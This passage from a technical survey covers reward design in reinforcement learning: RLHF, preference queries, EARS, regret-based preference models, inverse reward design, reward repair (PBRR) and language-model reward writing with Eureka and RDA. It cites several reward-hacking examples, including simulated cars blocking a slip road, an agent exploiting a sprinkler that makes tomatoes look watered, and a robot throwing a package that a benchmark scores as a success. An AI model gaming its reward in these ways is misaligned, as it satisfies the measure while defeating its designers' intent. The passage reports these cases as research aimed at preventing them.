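In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues combined this method with deep learning. They trained a neural network to predict which of two short clips of behaviour people would prefer, then used its output as the reward for training an agent. People then compared new clips of the agent's behaviour, providing more data for the network. This became the best-known form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Other researchers later applied it to language models by having people compare answers instead of clips. *Alignment as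 Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational technique of current AI alignment, used by all the leading labs. Part of its appeal is that people can rank answers by helpfulness without anyone having to define "helpfulness".

### Choosing what to ask

A demonstration records an action at every step, while a choice between two behaviours gives at most one bit of information. Bıyık's thesis proposes asking for more informative answers, such as a ranking of several behaviours or a mark on a scale showing how much better one is than another. It also has the program choose its questions carefully.

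One approach, volume removal, picks the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate rewards. Another picks the question with the highest mutual information between the answer and the reward:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[H(\text{answer} \mid R)\bigr]$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second subtracts any uncertainty that would remain even if the reward were known, as when two drives are so similar that the expert would have to guess. Suppose every $C$ from 40 to 80 is equally likely and the expert makes no mistakes. Asking about six arrivals and one crash gives one bit, because either answer halves the range. Asking about nine arrivals and one crash gives no information, because the expert would prefer driving for every $C$ in the range.

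Calculating this exactly is hard for a neural network. A common substitute is to train several reward models on the same answers and ask about the pair on which their predictions differ most.

### EARS and imagined outcomes

RLHF normally needs real or simulated behaviour for people to compare, including bad behaviour, such as harmful insulin doses, that people are reluctant to collect. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes EARS, a method that avoids this need by using questions about outcomes that no agent has produced.

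In the first stage, two language models hold a structured conversation, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They start from a short description of the task and a list of what the agent can observe, and may also receive a description of the objectives. They propose objectives, discard any that the agent's observations cannot measure, and write each remaining one as a short Python function. For pandemic rules, the features might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity. The models also estimate the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over a whole course of behaviour.

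In the second stage, the program generates outcomes by drawing a total for each feature at random from its range. It pairs outcomes that differ in at most two features, which should make the trade-off easier to judge, and an expert picks the better one. For example, one pair might include an outcome with few critical cases under a long lockdown and another with more cases under looser rules. The program adds each answer to its data, chooses another informative pair, and finally fits one weight per feature. The reward is the weighted sum of the features.

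EARS can choose pairs in two ways. If answers may contain mistakes, it chooses pairs on which ten reward models disagree. If answers are assumed to be correct, it calculates the smallest and largest possible gap in return between a pair's two outcomes, across every set of weights consistent with the answers so far. A pair is worth asking about only if the gap could have either sign, and pairs with a wider range of gaps come first. In the car example, with $C$ between 40 and 80, this rule would skip the useless question about nine arrivals. But it would rate five, six and seven arrivals equally, although asking about six would halve the range of $C$.

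The researchers tested EARS on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and a group of self-driving cars on a highway, with two known rewards for each. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 courses of behaviour matched the known reward's ranking. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

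In one set of tests, a language model, Gemini 3, answered the comparison questions after reading a description of the objectives. The alternative was to give the same description to a language model and ask it to write the reward directly. A "realistic" description was meant to resemble what a careful person could write, while a "detailed" one came from a model that had seen the known reward's code. The table shows four of the six rewards:

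| Known reward | Direct, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct, detailed | EARS, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: critical cases, strictness, changes of rule | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: mainly health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Highway: average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A very detailed description often produced no better a reward than no description. For the insulin reward based on health risk, writing the reward directly scored 0.21 with the detailed description and 0.16 with none, a difference well within the variation between runs. Details helped when the objective was simple, such as average speed on the highway, where they raised the score from 0.67 to 1.00.

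The insulin result suggests that language models, like people, can compare two outcomes more easily than they can turn a set of priorities into numbers. But EARS did much worse on the two rewards missing from the table. With the detailed description, it scored 0.32 on a pandemic reward that also penalised tightening the rules when infections were low, and 0.20 on a highway reward that balanced speed against safe distances. On the highway reward, it did worse than direct writing when both used the realistic description.

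In other tests, the researchers based the answers on the known reward instead of asking the language model. EARS's score on the pandemic reward rose from 0.32 to 0.73, so the language model's answers were probably a large part of the reason for the low score. The known reward can't score imagined outcomes directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute to its ranking of 500 courses of behaviour. They tested EARS on the same 500, which may have somewhat inflated the higher score. The first stage also mattered in these tests. When EARS drew imagined outcomes from the raw observations instead of the designed features, its scores on the two insulin rewards fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07.

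No human expert answered any of the questions, and nobody trained an agent on the resulting rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge outcomes that could never happen. EARS draws each feature separately, so it might generate a pandemic with hardly any critical cases and no free hospital beds. The tests with known rewards used 1,000 error-free answers or 2,000 noisy ones. At a minute each, 2,000 answers would take an expert more than 33 hours.

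*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) takes a related approach, in which people compare clips from a learned simulation and can give several safety reasons for each choice. Clips from a good simulation should be more plausible than random totals, but someone must first collect enough experience to build the simulation.

### Total reward or distance from the best choice

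All these methods need an assumption about how people judge which of two behaviours is better, and most assume that people prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues dispute this for short clips. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

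Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\bigr]$$

$V^*$ is the expected return from a state if the agent acts optimally from then on. $Q^*$ is the expected return if it first takes the action shown in the clip and then acts optimally. The difference, $V^* - Q^*$, is the expected return lost by taking that action, called the regret. The regret model replaces the return in the Bradley-Terry formula with the negative of the regret.

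This changes what we can learn from a comparison. Suppose driving carries a 10% risk of a crash and a crash has a penalty of 50, so driving is worth 4 and parking 0. Driving then has no regret, even if it ends in a crash, while parking has a regret of 4. Someone who judges by regret would therefore prefer a drive that ended in a crash to a car that stayed parked. From this preference we can infer that the crash penalty $C$ is below 90, whereas from a judgement by total reward we could infer only that crashing is worse than parking.

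Adding a constant to the reward for every step also leaves comparisons based on total reward unchanged if the two clips have the same length, because both totals change equally. The answers would therefore be the same for -1 per step as for +1 per step, although only the first gives an agent a reason to reach its goal, as explained earlier. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to identify the optimal policies, and that answers based on total reward are not always enough.

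To study how people judge, the researchers taught participants to steer a delivery van around a grid, with all rewards expressed in dollars. They then collected 1,812 comparisons from the 50 participants who showed they understood the task. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave people's answers a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for total reward and 50% for guessing. The regret model therefore described these people better, though neither model predicted their answers well. Both models led to near-optimal driving when data were plentiful, and the regret model had a clearer advantage when data were scarce.

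Choosing the wrong model may do little harm if the agent's situation never changes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by total reward. The program then learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one, and treats this as the reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that maximising this mistaken reward still leads to an equivalent optimal policy. If a crash loses 50 points, the program would learn that parking at 5% risk loses 7 points and driving at 20% risk loses 2. An agent that minimises these losses acts correctly in both cases, but they give it no direct guidance at 10% risk.

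The regret model has a more serious difficulty in tasks without an agreed best strategy. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which becomes less true as their expertise decreases. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a judge's false belief can corrupt the reward. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right side of a grid, and wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip of the robot moving left. The grid does not wrap around, and a program that assumes the person knows this will wrongly infer that there is something valuable on the left.

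Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by the rewards in it plus $V(s_T)$, the person's own estimate of what will follow:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The false belief then goes into $V$, and the reward $r$ still depends only on the treasure. They prove that this separation works if a reward can express the person's long-term preferences and the person compares clips by consistently imagining how each would continue. The proof also assumes that nothing in a clip permanently affects the distant future, which is a hard assumption to make in medicine or driving.

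People may also misjudge the agent's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a choice between a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If people prefer it for that reason, but training produces an imperfect driver, the car may go over the edge. The researchers argue that people should judge actions by what the agent will be able to do after training. In their experiment, simple prompts about the agent's abilities changed people's preferences. A developer can therefore improve the answers by telling people how good the agent is likely to be, though that can be hard to know before training.

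### Are preferences the right target?

Even a perfect model of people's preferences might not describe how an AI system should behave. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, which a ranking alone leaves out. Two people may prefer the same treatment plan, one because it is safer and the other because it is cheaper, and then disagree about a safer but more expensive plan.

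Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that RLHF usually doesn't collect personal preferences. Developers ask raters how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is harmful, so raters judge how good it is as an answer. On this view, comparisons are evidence about the real target, which is a standard such as that of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate such standards for each role an AI system plays.

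The wording of the question therefore matters. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. That may fairly measure enjoyment, but it doesn't settle whether the model should write them. Likewise, a passenger comparing two drives could give different answers to "Which would you rather ride in?" and "Which was better driving?", especially if the faster drive frightened a cyclist.

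*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people giving judgements. They might extend the designers' own judgement, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own. Their role affects what to do when they disagree. If five doctors are giving evidence about which treatment is safer, the one who disagrees may simply be wrong. If five residents have the authority to decide how cars should drive on their street, outvoting one of them needs a different justification.

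Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another, such as planning a trip, but doubt that these rewards will carry over to other contexts. Whether driving or medicine is narrow enough is debatable. A later section covers their further argument that some values have no common scale.

One reply is that comparisons are useful because there is no agreed ideal. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, draws on non-ideal theory, a position in political philosophy which holds that we can reduce clear injustices without first describing a perfectly just society. RLHF similarly uses local comparisons, reduces harms and revises the result. In a 2026 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison argues that the lack of fixed principles is a strength when people hold many different values. This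 is a good reason to use comparisons before the philosophical questions are settled. The argument is weaker where harm is hard to see, because people can correct only the faults they notice.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises a different objection, which applies to both RLHF and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' remedy. It agrees that preferences are the wrong target, but argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often make societies work badly. If the people negotiating a standard hold harmful values, the standard they agree on may endorse those values.

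## Treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants

Methods that learn from comparisons usually start with no reward at all, even though most experts can write down a rough one. Such a reward is informative, but an agent that takes it literally will also act on its designer's mistakes. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating it as evidence of what the designer wants. They point out that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and makes sure that it leads to good behaviour there. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but weak evidence about any others, where the agent should stay uncertain. Most of the faulty rewards that Booth and colleagues collected fit this description, since they worked only in easy layouts.

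Taking a reward literally may also become more dangerous as agents improve. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes will do worse than one that acts at random, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. A weak agent with the same reward is harmless because it lacks the skill to reach the extreme outcomes that the reward wrongly favours.

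### From one written reward to many possible true ones

Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote, $w^*$ the true weights, and $\tilde M$ the training environment, meaning the situations the designer pictured. As before, the return is a weighted sum of features. An agent trained on $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ will behave in some way, with average feature counts $\tilde\phi$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers are more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training scores well on the true reward:

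$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\eta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\bigr)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}$$

Here $\eta$ is how reliable the designer is. At zero, the designer writes rewards at random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any candidate $w$ is the true reward:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\bigl(\eta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\bigr)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\bigl(\eta\, w \cdot \phi_{w'}\bigr)\,dw'$$

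The integral runs over every reward $w'$ that the designer could have written, and $\phi_{w'}$ denotes the feature counts that $w'$ would have produced in training. The written reward affects the result only through $\tilde\phi$, so two written rewards that produce the same behaviour in training count as the same evidence.

Suppose the car's designer considers only trips with a 5% risk of a crash, and writes a crash penalty of 5 when the right number is 50. At 5% risk, any penalty below 190 makes driving the best choice. If the designer could have written any penalty from 0 to 380, half the options lead to driving and half to parking. With $\eta = 1$, the chance that the designer writes a penalty that leads to driving is 99.99% if the true penalty is 5, 99.9% if it is 50, 88% if it is 150 and 5% if it is 250. A written penalty of 5 is therefore almost equally good evidence for a true penalty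 of 5 and for one of 50. At a 20% risk, an agent that takes the written penalty literally drives and expects 7 points, but the true value of driving could be anything from 8 to about -30.

The normalising term $\tilde Z$ compares what the designer wrote with what the designer could have written instead. Without it, the inference would favour whichever true reward gives the most points to the observed behaviour, which for the car is a crash penalty of zero. People interpret language similarly. If someone says some of the apples are red, we infer that not all are, because the speaker could have said "all".

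This term also makes the method hard to compute. For every candidate true reward, the calculation must include every reward the designer might have written, and finding the behaviour each would produce means solving a whole planning problem. An exact calculation is feasible for the car, which has only two possible behaviours, but not for most tasks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first plans for only a random sample of possible written rewards. The second replaces the integral over rewards with one over trajectories, which turns the problem into maximum-entropy IRL. The agent works out the best behaviour for the written reward in the training environment, then treats it as if an expert had demonstrated it $\eta$ times.

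### Lava that the designer forgot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly and avoid grass. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer never considered.

If the features count squares of each terrain, every route on a training map has a lava count of zero. The weight on lava is multiplied by zero in both the numerator and $\tilde Z$, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats each terrain separately, the designer's written reward leaves the robot's uncertainty about lava unchanged.

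The robot still needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Maximising the average return over all the candidate rewards is the same as using one average reward, which throws the uncertainty away. The researchers instead draw a sample of rewards $w_i$ from the posterior and have the robot assume the worst of them at each step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i \; w_i \cdot \phi(s)$$

Dirt and grass score about the same under every sampled reward, but lava scores very badly under some of them, so the robot walks around the lava.

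Worst-case planning, unlike ordinary planning, needs a reference point. Suppose the car in the example has a 20% risk of crashing and the penalty could be anywhere from 0 to 190. If parking always counts as zero, driving is worth -30 at worst, so the car parks. The car drives if driving counts as zero instead, because parking is then worth -8 at worst. The researchers got the best results in Lavaland by measuring rewards relative to the robot's average behaviour in training, so that the robot falls back on familiar behaviour when in doubt.

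A robot that took the reward literally often crossed the lava, while the robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided it when its features identified the terrain. In another test, two sensors agreed everywhere in training, but in testing one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The designer might have meant either sensor, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

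The researchers then removed the terrain labels and gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each square. The method still worked well when the written reward was a formula fitted to those measurements. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, and which could mistake lava for a target. No human designers took part in these tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

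### Asking the designer for more

Follow-up questions can help an agent learn what a written reward leaves out. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants cheap flights but would pay $5 more to avoid a layover and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. She writes a reward that penalises price and layovers. Her agent correctly picks a $7 flight, so she never notices that she left out overnight flights. From this reward, inverse reward design can learn only that the $7 flight was the best available.

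Their method asks Alice to choose between two rewards that would each lead to an inferior flight, a $6 overnight one or an $8 daytime one. By choosing the second, she reveals a preference about overnight flights that her original reward could not show. In tests with simulated designers, asking as few as five questions, each offering a small random set of rewards, gave better results on new problems than ordinary inverse reward design. Selecting the most informative questions improved results further.

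The general theory behind this approach is the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2016. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a game in which a human and a robot act in turn and share one reward function, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. Both know the prior over $\theta$, and a solution is a pair of policies that together maximise the expected return. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) stresses that each action serves both to earn reward and to signal what the human knows. Writing a reward function is one such signal. The robot has a reason to ask questions or accept correction, because the human has information about the reward they both want to maximise. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the robot can be unsure which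 utility function the human has, but not whether the human has one. The section after next considers the possibility that the human has none.

### A separate reward for each environment

Designers usually want a single reward that works everywhere, and they often find that fixing the behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and treat each one as evidence. This is independent reward design. If the designer's errors in different environments are unrelated, the likelihoods multiply:

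$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1, \ldots, \tilde w_N) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

Suppose the car's designer writes a crash penalty of 5 for ordinary roads, where the risk of a crash is 5%, and 100 for icy roads, where it is 20%. The first penalty is evidence that the designer wants the car to drive at a 5% risk, and the second that the designer wants it to park at 20%, although the two penalties contradict each other if taken literally. If the designer makes no mistakes, the true penalty is between 40 and 190, which is the same range a program would infer from watching an expert make those two choices.

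Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people who adjusted rewards for five grid maps and 60 who did so for a simulated robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase. Everyone used both methods. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, and the combined reward's shortfall from the best possible return in new environments was 69.8% smaller. Applying inverse reward design to the single rewards improved them, but they remained worse than the combined ones, so writing rewards separately has a benefit beyond that of inverse reward design.

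The advantage depends on splitting a hard problem into easy ones. It was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types and largely disappeared when each contained two or all five. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

The participants also saw the path the robot should take, so the study shows that people can encode a known behaviour more easily when they work on one environment at a time. In medicine or driving, they would first have to decide what the right behaviour was.

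### Repairing a reward only where it errs

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward at least works in training. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, deal with rewards that fail even there. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the expert's reward and learns a correction $g$ from comparisons:

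$$\hat r(s, a, s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

In each round, the program trains an agent on the current reward. A person then compares the agent's behaviour with a reference policy's, such as one that copies past practice. The program then refits $g$ to all the comparisons so far.

The loss function has three terms, the first of which is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second penalises any correction to the scores of behaviours in pairs that the expert's reward already ranked correctly. In pairs it ranked wrongly, the third penalises corrections to the score of the preferred behaviour. This favours fixing a wrong ranking by lowering the score of the worse behaviour, which makes sense if the expert's mistake was to reward something too generously. That assumption may be wrong, so the second and third terms lose influence as the answers accumulate.

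When the car's crash penalty is 5, a drive with four arrivals and one crash scores 35, while staying parked scores 0. The expert prefers parking, so PBRR lowers the score of the drive. This preference alone doesn't show whether the expert set the value of arrivals or of crashes too high. But the reward also ranks eight safe arrivals above parking, and the expert agrees, so the second term discourages changes to the value of arriving. PBRR therefore makes most of the correction to the value of the crash.

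The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with flawed rewards:

| Task | What the flawed reward led to | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Strict lockdowns even when infections were low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Low treatment costs at the expense of health | 1,521 |
| Highway traffic | Self-driving cars blocking a slip road to keep the highway fast | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Going to a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |

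After two rounds, PBRR scored substantially higher than every alternative on three of the tasks. On traffic, it matched a method that learned a reward from comparisons alone. In the tomato grid, PBRR had surpassed every alternative after 722 comparisons, while the comparisons-only method had still not learned the task after 1,800. That method rewarded the agent for being on any tomato square, so the agent stayed on one. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the experiments with nine runs of each method, no alternative significantly outperformed PBRR on any task after the first round.

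These are large reductions relative to other methods, but two rounds of the pandemic task still require 12,482 comparisons. An expert who spent a minute on each would need more than 200 hours. The researchers generated all the answers from the known true reward, and performance in the tomato grid fell when they made the answers much noisier.

The expert's reward also has to contain some useful information. PBRR could not repair a randomly generated reward, although it did nearly as well with a random reference policy as with a sensible one. PBRR can also stop improving the reward too early. Once the agent reliably beats the reference policy, the answers agree with the reward, so there is no reason to change it, even if a better policy exists.

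### Is the posterior any better than its assumptions?

The main objection to inverse reward design is that its posterior is only as good as the prior, the features and the model of the designer. In the lava example, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior, so a robot whose prior ruled out harmful lava would walk into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum of them would approximate the true reward.

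The model of the designer may be the weakest part of inverse reward design. It assumes that designers' mistakes are unrelated, but many of Booth and colleagues' participants made the same mistake of scoring states one at a time. It also assumes that the training behaviour was nearly what the designer wanted. In the traffic task, a robot using this method would take the blocked slip road as evidence that the designer wanted it blocked. Someone must also tell the robot which situations the designer had in mind. If that list wrongly includes icy roads, the robot will rely on the written reward on ice.

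Taking the reward literally also requires an assumption, because it treats the designer's numbers as certain to be right everywhere. That is harder to defend than almost any prior a careful person would choose. A cautious planner doesn't need an accurate prior, only one that gives some weight to rewards close to the true one. But if the prior is very broad, the agent will avoid almost everything new.

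Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation with the written one in the situations that a reference policy visits, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. On tasks including traffic, pandemic rules and insulin dosing, this gave better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, with competitive true returns. A version that relied on known features lost some of its advantage when the test reward used different ones, while the general version hardly changed. The method uses no prior over rewards, but somebody has to choose the correlation, and they say there is no principled way to do so.

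### What caution costs

In the car example, where the penalty could be anything up to 190, a worst-case planner always assumes 190. It therefore never drives at a higher risk than the 5% its designer pictured. If the true penalty is 50, this caution saves 2 points on every trip with a 20% risk but gives up 4 points on every trip with a 10% risk.

Caution can also slow learning, because an agent that avoids what it is unsure about learns little about it. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach on simulated robot tasks, where exploration is easier to accept than on a road. While the agent can still ask for comparisons, its planner gives a bonus to uncertain courses of action, including those whose reward is uncertain. On most tasks, it succeeded earlier than planners without the bonus.

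Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, offer a compromise between the average and the worst case. Their agent maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[J] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}[J]$$

where $J$ is the policy's expected return, which varies with the candidate reward. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average of $J$ over the least favourable rewards. With $\alpha = 0.95$, these are the worst 5%. Suppose every crash penalty from 0 to 190 is equally likely and the crash risk is 8%. Driving is then worth 1.6 on average and -5.6 in the worst 5% of cases, so the car drives only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.78.

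Brown and colleagues applied this to a factory deciding when to replace machine parts. Leaving old parts in place costs little on average but could cost a great deal. An agent that considered only the average never replaced anything, while the most cautious one always replaced the parts of the oldest machines. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ lowered the average return slightly and greatly improved results in the worst cases. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to tasks with continuous states and actions. Both versions require someone to choose $\lambda$, and a designer who could not say how many arrivals a crash is worth may find it just as hard to say how much average performance to give up for safety.

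## Language models that write and revise reward functions

Participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment each tried about four rewards in an hour. A language model can write dozens as short programs and revise the best ones based on how agents trained on them behave. This is iterative reward design, the same loop of writing, training, inspecting and revising that experts go through by hand. With a language model, the expert may only have to describe the task in words.

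People can read and challenge the resulting code as they can any other written reward. Running the code on thousands of simulated robots at once also takes little compute. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the compute needed to run a large neural network as the reward.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) made this approach popular. It used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. On 83% of them, these rewards worked better than the ones written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, even though the training settings suited the human-written rewards. Combined with training in stages, Eureka's rewards also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen rapidly, which no simulated hand of that type had done before.

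### One round of Eureka

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) documents a round in which Eureka had to teach a simulated robot arm to press a button:

1. **Candidates.** The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. It writes eight reward functions.
2. **Checks.** The program runs each function briefly to catch coding errors. All eight passed.
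3. **Training.** A separate agent trains on each reward for a million steps.
4. **Scoring.** The simulator's own success test records how often each trained agent presses the button. The best agent succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did.
5. **Selection.** Eureka keeps the reward that produced the best agent and drops the other seven.
6. **Feedback.** The language model receives the winning code, its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. In this run, the parts included one for reaching the button and one for pressing it. The model then writes the next batch as revisions of the winner.

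The record in the last step matters because a success rate doesn't show why a reward failed. If the reaching part rises during training while the pressing part stays flat, the model can rescale or rewrite the pressing part.

The same model produced all eight candidates from the same instructions, so a user who asked for only one reward could have received the one that scored 0%. The original Eureka generated 16 rewards per round for five rounds and repeated the search five times, for a total of up to 400 rewards per task.

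Much of the benefit seems to come from trying many candidate reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View* compared ways of generating 16 candidates on ten robot-arm tasks. On seven of them, writing all 16 at once worked about as well as spreading them over several rounds with feedback. Feedback helped on the other three, which were among the harder ones.

### The score that picks the winner

Eureka's search can be written as

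$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that results from training on reward $R$ in environment $M$, and $F$ is the score in step 4. $F$ defines the task, while $R$ only has to make it easier to learn. Ma, Liang and colleagues describe the goal as finding a shaped reward for a true reward that may be hard to optimise directly. Eureka therefore automates reward shaping, but someone else has to supply $F$.

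The car example shows how much this leaves undone. Suppose half of all trips carry a 5% risk of a crash and half carry a 20% risk. A language model proposes three rewards that differ only in the crash penalty:

| Crash penalty in the candidate reward | What the trained car does | Trips that end in arrival | Trips that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always drives | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 50 | Drives only at 5% risk | 47.5% | 2.5% |
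| 500 | Never drives | 0% | 0% |

The first reward wins if $F$ counts arrivals, and the third wins if $F$ counts crashes. The second wins only if $F$ penalizes a crash between 4 and 19 times as much as it rewards an arrival. Anyone who could write that $F$ would already know how to weigh crashes against arrivals, which is the number the expert was missing.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to Eureka in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They note that a score is not always available and that designing one may be no simpler than designing the reward.

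Eureka is still useful where people have agreed on a score. Knox and colleagues complained that driving researchers mixed their shaping terms with the definition of the task, and a search that keeps $F$ and $R$ separate avoids this. In medicine, stakeholders would first have to agree on how to weigh survival against side effects, and Eureka could then search for a reward that an agent can learn from.

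### Choosing by video

Some methods don't use a benchmark score. *A Bird's-Eye View* calls these unsupervised and methods like Eureka supervised. Most unsupervised methods use a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to judge how the trained agents behave.

Lee and colleagues developed the Reward Design Agent (RDA) because agents trained on Eureka's rewards often reached the goal in the wrong way. In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. The robot trained on Eureka's reward threw the package instead, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

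RDA has GPT-5 split the instruction into subtasks, watch videos of each trained agent, score every subtask from 0 to 1 and explain the score. The reward with the highest average goes into the next round. In one round of the package task, the robot leaned its torso against the box instead of using its hands. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the box a score of 0.5, reworded the subtask and changed the code so that the reward for pushing became

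$$r_{\text{push}} = r_{\text{forward}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

where $c_{\text{left}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ measure each hand's contact with the box. If either hand comes off, moving the box forward earns nothing.

On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the human-written rewards. Its success rate of 0.42 was slightly below Eureka's. On 12 shorter tasks with a robot arm, the gap in following instructions was much smaller, with RDA at 0.95 and Eureka at 0.87. Most of the improvement came from watching the videos, a step that alone raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82 in a test on two tasks.

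Another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned these instruction scores from videos. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 miss the same faults, RDA will look better than it is. Lee and colleagues report no human ratings to check this.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues used a similar approach to train a driver for the racing game Gran Turismo. GPT-4o wrote the rewards, and GPT-4.1 compared every pair of trained drivers using video and driving data. One of the researchers then commented on the winner. Since training is slow, the system saved the comparisons and used them to screen later rewards before training agents on them. It was likely to drop any new reward that ranked old drives differently from the saved comparisons.

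The resulting drivers were competitive with GT Sophy, an agent that had beaten top human players using a reward refined by experts. The researchers could confirm this afterwards because races have a finishing order. They also mention the goal to "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship", but they couldn't confirm sportsmanship in the same way.

REvolve (2025) ranks rewards for tasks such as driving by having people compare videos. This provides a human standard but requires new comparisons as the search continues. *WATERFALL* (2026) uses no goal or task description and selects rewards through tournaments judged only from images. It beat other methods on tasks where the agent has to uncover parts of its surroundings, although several of them did about as well when everything was visible from the start. Without a stated goal, the judge's preferences define the task, which makes the method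 a poor fit for medicine.

### What a common benchmark found

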